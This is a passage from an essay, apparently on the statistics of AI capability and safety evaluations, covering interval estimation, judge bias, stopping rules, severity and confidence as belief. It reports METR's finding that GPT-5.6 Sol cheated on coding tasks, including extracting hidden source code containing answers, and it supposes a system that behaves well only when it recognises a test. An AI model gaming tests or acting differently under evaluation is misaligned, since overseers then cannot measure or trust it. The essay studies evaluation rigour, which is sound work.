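| The systems | The definition of the group | The average success of systems in the group |

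Miller separates the effects of outputs and tasks with a formula. Let x be the system's chance of passing a given task, σ² the variance of its score over repeated attempts at that task, and n the number of tasks. If the tester draws the tasks independently and the system attempts each once, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) ÷ n.

Var(x) measures how much the chance of passing differs between tasks. E[σ²] is the variance due to luck within a task, averaged over tasks.

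Suppose the tester repeats the invented test and finds that the system always passes 55 of the 100 tasks, always fails 31, and passes each of the other 14 half the time. It therefore passes 62 on average. If only the outputs vary, the count has a standard deviation of √(14 × 0.25), or about 1.9, and the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 66%. If the tasks vary as well, the interval is the earlier one of 52.5% to 71.5%. Only the narrower interval lies wholly above a threshold of 55%. The invented rule concerned tasks of this kind in general, so the tester should report the wider interval.

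Random variation in outputs alone can still matter a good deal. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, warns that one system's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two systems. More attempts at each task reduce this noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, as with Anthropic's ten runs of the same bug reports. In one of Miller's examples, the system's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Compared with one attempt at each task, two attempts cut the variance of the average score by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

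A tester could instead remove the randomness by setting the system's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change the true rate. In one of his examples, a system answers true-or-false questions correctly two-thirds of the time at the normal setting and three-quarters of the time at zero. If the public will use the system at the normal setting, testing it at zero gives a steadier measurement, but of the wrong rate.

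Graders are another source of error. Many tests now use a language model as the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. On many measures of agreement for numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement between the judge and human raters was "almost perfect".

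A biased grader can raise the chance of a false rejection well above the stated significance level. Suppose a judge passes 10% of the attempts it should fail and fails 5% of those it should pass. A system with a true rate of 50% then gets a passing mark 52.5% of the time. In the 100-task test, with the cut-off at 59 passes, the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis rises from 4.4% to about 11.5%. With 10,000 tasks the tester would almost certainly reject it, because a larger sample measures the judge's pass rate more precisely but doesn't remove the judge's bias. Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a small part of the sample, estimate the judge's bias from those grades, and correct the result. The corrected interval then estimates the rate at which people would pass the system.

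Trials are easy to miscount in elicitation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers experts who probe a system for harmful behaviour and choose each prompt based on the last answer. An expert who sends a hundred such prompts has run one trial, because the prompts depend on each other. If five experts each send 100 prompts and three of them get one harmful answer each, counting prompts gives 3 out of 500, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.7%. Counting experts gives 3 out of 5, with an interval of about 15% to 95%. An official worried about determined attackers needs the count of experts, even though its interval is much wider.

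Repeated training runs would produce different weights each time, so a frequency over them describes the training method. This might help a regulator who wants to approve a method, but a decision on releasing one system concerns that system's existing weights. A group of systems can also be a source of priors, but the frequency in the group does not measure the system under test.

### Five responses to one prompt

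Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 held-out prompts, and for four of them Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

The true rate could therefore mean either the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response in five tries or the share of all responses that are harmful. The second is closer to what users encounter, since a user typically receives one response at a time. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

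Even a published count of responses would not have been enough to calculate an interval, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With m = 5, the 1,640 responses are worth 1,640 independent ones if ρ is 0, about 547 if ρ is 0.5, and only 328 if ρ is 1.

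If all five responses to each of the four prompts had been harmful, a tester who treated all 1,640 responses as independent trials, 20 of them harmful, would get an interval of about 0.7% to 1.9%. That is less than half as wide as the interval from the prompts, although the extra responses contain no new information. But the card reports that in one flagged case the system was disrupted in about half of its responses, so the correlation there was high but not perfect. Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

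Groups of related questions cause the same problem. Miller calculated standard errors for real results from Anthropic's systems with and without allowing for these groups. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points if he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 if he allowed for the shared passages. If the larger figure is right, a "95%" interval built from the smaller one has about 48% coverage when the tester draws new passages. In RACE-H, another reading test, allowing for shared passages increased the standard error by only about 10%.

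### When the tester stops

In 1976 the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips pointed out that a p-value also depends on when the experimenter planned to stop, which the results don't show. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tests the hypothesis that it is fair, and gets nine heads and three tails in 12 tosses. If the plan was to toss 12 times, the p-value is the probability of nine or more heads in 12 tosses, which is 299 ÷ 4,096, or 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the probability that the third tail takes at least 12 tosses to arrive. This is the same as the probability of at most two tails in the first 11 tosses, which is 67 ÷ 2,048, or 0.033. The same 12 tosses are therefore significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not under the first.

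Many Bayesians consider this a reason to reject p-values altogether, because they think a judgement about the coin shouldn't depend on tosses that the person might have made but didn't. If θ is the coin's chance of heads, the probability of the observed result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The constants 220 and 55 cancel when we compare two values of θ, so the posterior is the same under both plans.

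Frequentists answer that the plan affects how often people go wrong. Suppose a tester collects results in five equal batches, runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each, and stops as soon as one is significant. The tester will reject a true hypothesis about 14% of the time. An official often depends on tests that the developer ran and chose when to stop, so a limit on how often such tests mislead is worth having, even though a Bayesian can reply that the tester's intentions don't change what the data show. A reader told that Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 should therefore ask whether Anthropic settled on 46 and 29 before it saw any results. If it didn't, error rates calculated for a fixed number of trials may not apply.

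### How to score a cheat

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the scoring rule mattered far more than sampling error (METR, 2026). METR estimates a system's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the system completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

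GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
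|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the usual interval is about three and a half times the estimate. Counting cheats as successes multiplies the estimate by at least 24, which puts it far above the interval. This is not a flaw in the interval, which accounts for the limited number of tasks and attempts but keeps the rule for scoring cheats fixed in every imagined repetition.

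Each way of scoring cheating attempts measures something different. Counting them as failures measures how often the system finishes a task within the rules, and probably understates its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often it gets a passing mark by any means. This may interest someone worried about misuse of loopholes, but a loophole in a test environment may not exist in real work. Leaving the attempts out makes the result depend on which tasks the system cheated on, and it left METR without data for several of the informative long tasks.

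METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the system's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An official may find this reasoning persuasive, but the 95% from the usual interval does not apply to it.

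### From the test to use

A release decision depends on how the system will behave in use, but the stated level is based only on trials run in a test. Kaur lists three conditions for applying test results to use. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those the system will receive in use, and good behaviour must carry over to inputs unlike those in the test. A confidence level addresses only the first of these conditions.

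Suppose a system causes harm only on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 test prompts but half of all requests in deployment. A test of 500 prompts will probably find no harm, and its interval for the harm rate on test prompts will be correct, even though half of the requests in deployment could lead to harm. To rule this out, the tester needs evidence about how the test prompts relate to the requests in deployment, which more prompts drawn the same way don't provide.

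Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. This evidence is limited because the messages came mostly from ordinary use, while the test prompts imitate attacks. As Kaur notes, the test prompts could differ greatly from everyday messages and still resemble real attacks.

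The problem is worse when a system behaves differently in situations it recognises as tests, because testing then changes the rate. Suppose a system would act harmfully in 20% of a given kind of situation, but recognises 90% of test situations as tests and always behaves well in those. Its rate in the test is 2%. After 1,000 trials with 20 failures, the tester would report an interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%, and more trials would only narrow it around 2%. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. That doesn't show that the system hid anything, and METR found some reassurance in how openly it misbehaved. METR was more worried about future systems that misbehave less visibly, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that checking for this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which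 traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

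## What can be said about one system without giving a probability

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as repeating the test, a frequentist can't say how probable it is that one system exceeds a threshold. A frequentist can still give an official a rule for acting on the result, a measure of how thoroughly the test probed a claim, and a measure of how badly the data fit a hypothesis. Anthropic's data-deduplication test of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 is simple enough to illustrate all three. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 trials and Opus 4 in 15 of 46, and the threshold rate was 20%.

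### From counts to p-values and intervals

Suppose Sonnet 4's true rate is exactly 20% and the trials are independent. The probability of exactly k successes in 29 trials is then

C(29, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(29 − k),

where C(29, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. For eight successes this is 4,292,145 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8²¹, or 0.101. Nine successes have a probability of 0.059, ten have 0.030, and eleven or more have 0.020 between them. These add up to 0.21, which is the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the true rate is 20% or lower. The same sum for 15 or more successes in 46 trials is 0.030. At the 5% level, then, Opus 4's result is significant and Sonnet 4's isn't.

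A computer finds an exact 95% interval by trial and error, repeating the calculation for other rates. For Sonnet 4, the lower end is 12.7%, the rate at which eight or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is 47.2%, the rate at which eight or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The exact interval for Opus 4 is 19.5% to 48.0%. The textbook formula, a bell-curve approximation, gives Sonnet 4 an interval of 11.3% to 43.9%, with an upper end more than three percentage points below the exact one. Arawjo considers such approximations unrealistic for small, custom test sets.

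Opus 4's interval contains 20% even though its p-value of 0.030 is below 5%, because the interval leaves 2.5% on each side and the p-value is above 2.5%. A tester who only wants to know whether the rate is above 20% can put the whole 5% on one side, which gives a lower limit of 21.3% for Opus 4 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4. Either choice is legitimate if made before the test, but a tester who chooses after seeing 15 successes can pick whichever conclusion they prefer.

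The counts also depend on Anthropic's pass mark, an F1 score of 80%. Anthropic reports median scores of 74.9% for Sonnet 4 and 76.2% for Opus 4, so at least half of each system's trials would have passed if the mark had been 74%.

### Neyman's rule for acting

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, divided the last stage of research into three parts. Scientists imagine some hypotheses, deduce what each implies about the data, and then decide on a particular action. He argued that only the deductions are reasoning and that the decision is an "act of will". He proposed calling the whole process inductive behaviour instead of inductive reasoning.

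Neyman's example was Fisher's analysis of crosses between mice. The p-value was below 0.01, and Fisher concluded that the departures from the expected proportions were "not fortuitous". Neyman objected that this doesn't follow, because a p-value that low would turn up about once in a hundred experiments even if the expected proportions were right. Neyman thought Fisher had taken a calculated risk. Fisher would design later experiments as if the departures were real, and if he was wrong there would be "some unpleasantness".

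For the deduplication test, a Neyman-style rule at the 5% level would treat a system as above the 20% threshold if it succeeded in at least 15 of 46 trials, or at least 10 of 29. Opus 4 just reaches the cut-off, and Sonnet 4 falls two successes short. An official who follows this rule restricts Opus 4 without having to believe that its true success rate exceeds 20%. She knows that the rule wrongly restricts a system with a true rate at or below 20% in no more than 3.0% of 46-trial tests and 4.9% of 29-trial tests.

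The rule also lets dangerous systems through. A system with a true rate of 30% would reach ten successes in 29 trials only about 36% of the time. We can find the best rule mathematically once somebody has decided what counts as doing well. Neyman (1977) acknowledged in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* that this decision is "a subjective matter, outside of mathematics". For an AI threshold, it depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

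Inductive behaviour suits a regulator who will judge hundreds of systems and wants to limit her mistakes. It is less helpful to someone judging only Opus 4, because the rule discards most of the data. Fifteen successes in 46 lead to the same action as 46 in 46, with the same stated error rate.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and econometrician Aris Spanos wanted to keep Neyman's error rates but draw conclusions from the actual result. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006), they set two conditions for good evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test must have had a very high probability of producing a result that agreed with the claim less well. They call that probability the severity with which the claim passes the test.

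The claim that Opus 4's true rate is above 20% agrees with its observed rate of 32.6%. If the claim were false, the true rate would be 20% or lower, and Opus 4 would have had fewer than 15 successes with a probability of at least 0.97. For Sonnet 4, the probability of fewer than eight successes is 0.79. (These figures follow the definition in words. Mayo and Spanos's printed formula is for continuous measurements, and applying it directly to these counts would also include a repeat of the same score, giving 0.99 and 0.89.)

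So far, severity is only one minus the p-value. It becomes more useful when the tester applies it to other claims about the same data.

| Claim about the true rate | Severity for Sonnet 4 (8 of 29) | Severity for Opus 4 (15 of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 15% | 0.94 | above 0.99 |
| Above 20% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Above 25% | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Above 30% | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Opus 4's result is good evidence that it is over the line but poor evidence that its true rate is above 30%, although it succeeded in almost a third of its trials. The confidence interval, from 19.5% to 48.0%, doesn't show this difference. Mayo and Spanos object that a confidence interval treats all the values inside it alike, even though the data may support some claims about those values much better than others.

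The severity of 0.97 is the probability of getting certain counts if the true rate is 20%. It was calculated without a prior, so it is not a 97% probability that Opus 4 is over the line, although an official will be tempted to read it that way. Mayo and Spanos also reject that reading. They write that severity measures "how well probed" a claim is, and that it is a property of the test, the result and the claim together.

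It is harder to say how much severity is enough. Mayo and Spanos recommend checking a few benchmark levels, without a universal cut-off. Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, shows that severity doesn't converge as the sample grows unless the threshold changes with the sample size. For example, if a system's true rate is exactly 20%, the severity of "above 20%" is about as likely to come out high as low, however many trials the tester runs. Few systems will have a true rate exactly equal to the one being tested, but if the two are close, severity could take a very large number of trials to settle.

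### Compatibility and surprise

The statistician Sander Greenland has a more modest use for the p-value. Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, treat it as a measure of how compatible the data are with a hypothesis and all the assumptions behind the calculation. They would rename the confidence interval a "compatibility interval". Because people so often mistake p-values for probabilities of hypotheses, they also suggest converting them to a different scale, the S-value or surprisal:

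s = −log₂(p).

Surprise is measured in bits, and s bits are as surprising as s heads in a row from a coin that is supposed to be fair. Sonnet 4's p-value of 0.21 is equivalent to 2.3 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that its true rate is 20% or lower, a little more than two heads in a row. Opus 4's p-value of 0.030 is equivalent to 5.0 bits, or five heads. The usual 5% cut-off is equivalent to 4.3 bits, which Rafi and Greenland consider weak evidence given how heavily people rely on it.

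They also want testers to calculate the figure for more than one hypothesis. In a study of antidepressants in pregnancy, the rate of autism was 61% higher among children whose mothers had filled prescriptions, and the interval ran from just below no difference to a 159% increase. The study reported no association because the result just missed significance. Rafi and Greenland calculated 4.3 bits against no association and only 1.4 bits against a doubled rate, so the data fitted a doubling much better than no association. Sonnet 4's result has the same pattern, with 2.3 bits against a true rate of 20% or lower but only 1.1 bits against a rate of 30% or higher.

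The bits can be evidence against a hypothesis but not for it, and they can also be evidence against the assumptions used to calculate them. If Opus 4's 46 trials were not independent, or if Anthropic stopped when the count looked interesting, the five bits could reflect that rather than a rate above 20%. No fixed number of bits marks the point where surprise becomes large. According to *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025), the comparison with coins is a benchmark, and how much surprise someone should tolerate depends on the stakes. An official might reasonably act on two bits, the equivalent of two heads in a row, if the danger were grave and the safeguards inexpensive.

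### Putting the burden on the other side

All these calculations started from the hypothesis that the system's true success rate is 20% or lower. Anthropic's test was meant to rule out a capability, so the hypothesis to reject is that the true rate is 20% or higher. Unusually few successes are evidence against that hypothesis.

If a system's true success rate is exactly 20%, the probability of no successes in 29 trials is 0.15% and the probability of exactly one is 1.12%, which gives 1.3% for one or fewer. Allowing two successes raises the total to 5.2%, just over the 5% level, so the system may succeed at most once. With 46 trials it may succeed at most four times, since the probability is 3.3% for four or fewer successes and 8.0% for five or fewer.

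| What the test shows at the 5% level | Successes in 29 trials | Successes in 46 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate is below 20% | 0 or 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Neither | 2 to 9 | 5 to 14 |
| The true rate is above 20% | 10 or more | 15 or more |

Sonnet 4's eight successes are in the middle row. A developer could truthfully report that its rate was "not significantly above" the 20% threshold, and a hurried reader would take this as good news, but the same report would be true of a system with a true rate of 30% in about 64% of 29-trial tests. Even five successes, an observed rate of 17%, would not show that the true rate was below 20%.

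Mayo and Spanos quote Neyman calling it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test has failed to reject it. He thought non-rejection supported the hypothesis only if the test had high power, say 95%, to detect an error that mattered. The 29-trial test has that much power only if the true rate is about 48% or more. Severity gives a slightly tighter bound because it uses the actual count. The claim that Sonnet 4's true rate is 20% or lower passes with a severity of only 0.11, while the claim that it is below 44% passes with 0.95. An official could rely on the second claim, but it doesn't show whether the rate is below a 20% threshold.

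Small tests, even when run honestly, also often fail to show that a safe system is safe. A system with a true rate of 10%, half the threshold, would have one success or fewer in only 20% of 29-trial tests, and four or fewer in 51% of 46-trial tests. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, sets up the rule-out problem as a one-sided test of this kind and applies it to published evaluations. It finds that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities relied on tests with too little power at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

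One of their remedies is a sequential test, which checks the evidence as the trials come in and stops when it is strong enough in either direction. Its stopping limits take the repeated checking into account. They calculate that this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For five capabilities, each test would have to meet a 1% level, and a system with 29 trials would miss that level if it succeeded even once.

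### Does the test's record bear on this system?

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still question its relevance to Opus 4. Neyman's error rate of 3.0% was the same before Anthropic ran any trials, and it would have been the same whatever the count. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) objects that frequentist measures of performance are averages over all the data sets that could have arisen, so they don't show how well the method has done with the one at hand. The official has just that data set and must decide about a single system.

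For Mayo, a test's ability to catch errors matters in each case as well as in the long run. Mayo (2004) argues that there is good reason to think an error is absent if the test didn't detect it but very probably would have if it were present. Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who scores very high on a difficult exam. Neyman could say that people who infer mastery from such scores are rarely wrong. Mayo and Spanos say that the score is evidence about this student, because someone who hadn't mastered the material would hardly ever have scored so high. Mayo regards good long-run performance as necessary for a sound inference but not sufficient, according to a review of her book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

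This seems right but incomplete. An alarm's record of detecting smoke is relevant to whether this kitchen is on fire, and an official would be foolish to ignore it. But the reply depends on what the test could detect. The deduplication test would probably have exposed a low success rate on deduplication, but not an inability to do other engineering work. The claim that Opus 4 can generally do two-to-eight-hour tasks has therefore not passed a severe test, regardless of the 0.97. Severity also leaves out anything else the official knows about the system, and a person deciding about one case would be reluctant to set that knowledge aside.

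Vos and Holbert (2019), in *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling*, try to do without imagined repetitions. When a poker commentator gives a player a 14% chance because six of the 44 unseen cards would win the hand, the 14% is a proportion of cards, and nobody has to imagine the hand being repeated forever. Vos and Holbert apply the same idea to a trial that randomly assigns 60 patients to two treatments, 30 to each, with 25 good outcomes in one group and 17 in the other. If the treatments make no difference to anyone, the same 42 patients would have done well in either group. Of all the ways to divide the 60 patients into two groups of 30, 4.7% produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and it relies only on the one random assignment that took place.

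For Sonnet 4, the equivalent is an urn with one ball marked "success" and four marked "failure". Someone could in principle list every possible sequence of 29 draws, with the ball returned each time, and about 21% of the sequences would contain eight or more successes. That proportion can be read as a probability only if a random process produced the actual results. Here that process would be Sonnet 4's random choice of words in 29 attempts at the same task, so the urn represents only that task.

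Vos and Holbert use this account to argue against the statistician Andrew Gelman, who holds that a valid p-value depends on what the researchers would have done if the data had been different. They describe a gambler who is rested and sober, knows the dealer, and correctly works out his chance of making a hand. His wife worries that if he plays too much he will end up tired and drunk in dishonest card rooms. She may be right about his future, but his calculation for this hand still holds. But the gambler knows the conditions he is playing under. An official who reads a developer's report usually doesn't know whether the developer would have run more trials after a worse count, so she is in much the same position as the wife.

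Without the repetitions, the 21% is easier to connect with the test Anthropic ran, but it still describes the urn. Vos and Holbert quote Fisher's remark that such probabilities "do not generally lead to any probability statements about the real world". They are more permissive about confidence intervals. In their example, a professor buys all 1,000 tickets in a lottery and divides them equally among 50 envelopes, one for each student. After the draw, but before anyone opens an envelope, a student named Bob says he has a 1 in 50 chance of holding the winning ticket. Vos and Holbert see no reason to correct him, although he has already either won or lost. If another student opens an envelope, Bob's chance changes to 1 in 49 or to zero. They think that a statement such as "there is a 95% chance that the mean lies between these limits" likewise calls for caution but not correction, as long as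 there is no other information about the population. An official who has read the rest of Anthropic's results on Sonnet 4 does have other information.

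## When a confidence level may serve as a degree of belief

An official reading a report could reason like Bob, the student with the unopened lottery envelope. The procedure behind the report produces intervals that contain the true rate 95% of the time. The interval she is reading came from that procedure, and she has no evidence about whether it is among the 95% that contain the true rate or the 5% that don't. So she should be 95% sure that it does.

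Coverage alone doesn't support this conclusion, as Neyman insisted. The conclusion also requires that she know nothing special about this interval, which is true only for some intervals and some readers.

Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, defends assigning probabilities to confidence intervals that testers have already calculated. He describes a flu test that detects 75% of infections and gives a negative result for 98% of healthy people. If 10% of patients have flu, a patient who tests positive has an 81% chance of having it. Doctors would still use the 81% even though she already either has flu or doesn't. Lee concludes that a fact can be settled and still have a probability for someone who doesn't know it.

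That seems right, but in the same example, seeing the result changes how sure a doctor should be. Among these patients, the test gives the correct answer 95.7% of the time, so a doctor who knew only that figure could reasonably be 96% sure of any result. Once she sees the result, she should be 81% sure of it if it is positive and 97% sure if it is negative.

### Direct inference and the Principal Principle

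Philosophers call the step from a known frequency or chance to a credence direct inference. *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (Williamson, 2022) gives the example of Cheesewright, who is 21. If 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and we know nothing more relevant about him, our credence that he will get one should be about 17%. The official's argument has the same form, with intervals in place of 21-year-olds.

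Williamson shows that this clashes with ordinary Bayesian reasoning if we always follow Reichenbach's advice about the narrowest class. Suppose we also know that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis get a cough. If we know Cheesewright has tuberculosis, our credence should be 97%. If we know he doesn't, or don't know either way, the narrowest class anyone has counted is all 21-year-olds, so our credence should be 17%. But our credence before learning whether he has tuberculosis has to be an average of the two credences we could have afterward, weighted by how likely we think each answer is. That average is 17% only if we are certain he doesn't have tuberculosis.

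If any 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, the coughing rate among those without it must be slightly below 17%. But nobody has counted how many have the disease, so an exact figure would have to come from a prior. The philosopher Henry Kyburg went further in *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, arguing that when direct inference and Bayesian methods conflict, we should keep direct inference and accept Bayesian procedures only when they fit within it.

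David Lewis proposed a version for chances in 1980, which he called the Principal Principle. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, write it in a form equivalent to

credence(A, given that the chance of A is x) = x.

Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should believe to degree 0.5 that it will. Lewis added the condition that the person's other evidence must be admissible, which roughly means that it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. Someone who has seen the coin land has inadmissible evidence and shouldn't stay at 0.5.

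Before the invented test of 100 security tasks, there was a 95% chance that the interval would contain the true rate. The official now knows that the interval runs from 52.5% to 71.5%. If she has no idea what rates such systems have, these endpoints give her little reason to think the draw was lucky or unlucky. If she knows that twenty similar systems all have true rates near 40%, an interval this high suggests an unlucky draw. Whether 95% can still serve as her degree of belief that the interval contains the true rate therefore depends on what she already knows about such systems.

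### Fisher's fiducial argument

Ronald Fisher thought he could derive a probability for the unknown quantity from the data without a prior. His fiducial argument, published in 1930, is easiest to follow when the standard error is known. Suppose a system scores 62% on a test with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Before the test, the error (the score minus the true rate) follows a bell curve centred on zero, whatever the true rate is.

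Fisher kept using the same bell curve for the error after the score was known. The true rate equals 62% minus the error, so it is 50% or lower exactly when the error is 12 points or more, which is at least 2.4 standard errors. An error that large has a probability of 0.8%. On Fisher's account, this is also the probability that the true rate is 50% or lower.

The step works only if the 62% score gives no evidence about the size of its error. For the official who knows of twenty similar systems near 40%, it is evidence of a large positive error. Fisher also required the score to be a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the data contain about the unknown quantity. Dennis Lindley showed in 1958 that, even then, fiducial probabilities agree with a Bayesian posterior only in problems that can be rewritten as an unknown value plus an error with a fixed distribution. Pawitan and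 his co-authors report that statisticians have practically abandoned the fiducial idea, partly because Fisher's use of the word "probability" caused much confusion.

### A 75% procedure that is never 75% sure

The argument can also fail for reasons other than outside knowledge. A standard counterexample uses two observations of an unknown value θ, each independently either θ − 1 or θ + 1 with probability one half. For example, a tester might take two readings from a gauge that always misreads by exactly one unit and is equally likely to read too high or too low.

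If the two readings differ, the tester reports the number midway between them. If they agree, the tester reports the shared reading minus one. Suppose θ is 10.

| Readings | Probability | Reported value | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11, in either order | 50% | 10 | Yes |
| 11 and 11 | 25% | 10 | Yes |
| 9 and 9 | 25% | 8 | No |

The report is correct 75% of the time, whatever the value of θ. It is therefore a 75% confidence procedure by Neyman's definition, and its intervals are single points.

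Someone who sees 9 and 11 is certain that θ is 10. Someone who sees 11 and 11 knows only that θ is 10 or 12, and when the readings match like this, the procedure is right half the time. The 75% is an average of 100% and 50%, and nobody who has seen the readings should adopt it as a degree of belief. The official's premise is false here for every possible data set, although she knows nothing about θ except what she learns from the readings.

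According to Mayo (1981), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made a similar point about the intervals that Neyman and Pearson's theory ranks as best. Such an interval may be reasonable before the data are seen (the "forward look") but no longer reasonable afterwards (the "backward look").

Real tests can have the same structure. Suppose a tester flips a coin to decide whether to run 25 tasks or 400, and always reports the pass rate plus or minus 16.4 points. If the true rate is near 50%, the standard error is 10 points with 25 tasks and 2.5 with 400. The interval contains the true rate in about 90% of the short tests and almost 100% of the long ones, which averages 95%. An official who can see that the tester ran 25 tasks should use 90% rather than 95%. The statistician David Cox published a similar example in 1958, with two measuring devices of different precision instead of two test lengths.

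### Relevant subsets and Paula's bets

Robert Buehler turned these examples into a general criterion in 1959 by imagining a betting game. The physicist Robert Cousins retells it with players called Peter and Paula. After each experiment Peter announces a 95% confidence statement. Because he claims to be right 95% of the time, he should be willing to offer odds of 19 to 1 against being wrong. Paula sees the same data, knows nothing more about the true value, and decides each time whether to bet. If she can find a strategy that makes money in the long run whatever the true value is, Peter ignored something in his own data when he stated 95%.

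To win, Paula needs what Buehler called a relevant subset. This is a group of possible data sets, recognisable from the data alone, in which coverage is either below the stated level for every true value or above it for every true value, and always by at least some fixed amount. If the gap always has the same sign but can be arbitrarily small, the subset is only semi-relevant.

The words "for every true value" matter because Paula doesn't know the true value. In most groups of data sets, coverage is too high for some true values and too low for others, so she can't tell which way to bet. A subset can meet this strict definition and still be hard to spot. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) examined one method for analysing measurements with related errors and found that the obvious groups, those with the largest or the smallest disagreements, did not qualify across the whole range. An approximate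 calculation suggested that a group combining extremely small and very large disagreements could qualify.

Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, describes a case from particle physics that could also arise in an uplift trial. Physicists often measure a quantity that can't be negative, such as the rate of a rare process, but error can push the measurement below zero. The standard 95% upper limit is the measurement plus 1.64 standard errors. If the measurement is more than 1.64 standard errors below zero, the limit is negative too, and therefore wrong, so Paula wins every bet she makes in those cases. She also profits by betting whenever the measurement is below zero, because she then wins at least 10% of the time and needs only 5% to break even.

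Suppose people with access to an AI system score 4 points lower than the control group in a trial, with a standard error of 5 points. The 95% upper limit on the uplift is then 4.2 points. If access to the system can't make people worse at the task, limits calculated from results below zero are right at most 90% of the time, whatever the true uplift. An official should therefore be less than 95% sure that the uplift is no more than 4.2 points.

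### The lost submarine

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) develops an older textbook example to show how much a confidence level can differ from a degree of belief. A 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line to its hatch, which is halfway along. Two bubbles rise, each from a random point along the submarine. The hatch must be within 5 metres of both bubbles, so they locate it precisely when they are far apart but hardly at all when they are close together.

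Four statisticians each propose a procedure whose intervals contain the hatch 50% of the time. The first uses the average position of the bubbles plus or minus 1.46 metres. The second uses the stretch between the bubbles. The third does the same but removes positions where the hatch can't be. It is the best of the four by Neyman's standard, because it includes wrong positions least often. The fourth, which is Bayesian, starts with all positions equally likely and uses the middle half of those still possible.

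The table compares two pairs of bubbles that have the same midpoint and gives positions in metres from a fixed mark. It lists each interval next to the share of such intervals that contain the hatch when the bubbles are that far apart.

| Procedure | Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 | Bubbles at −3.5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ± 1.46 | −0.2 to 2.7 (31%) | −0.2 to 2.7 (100%) |
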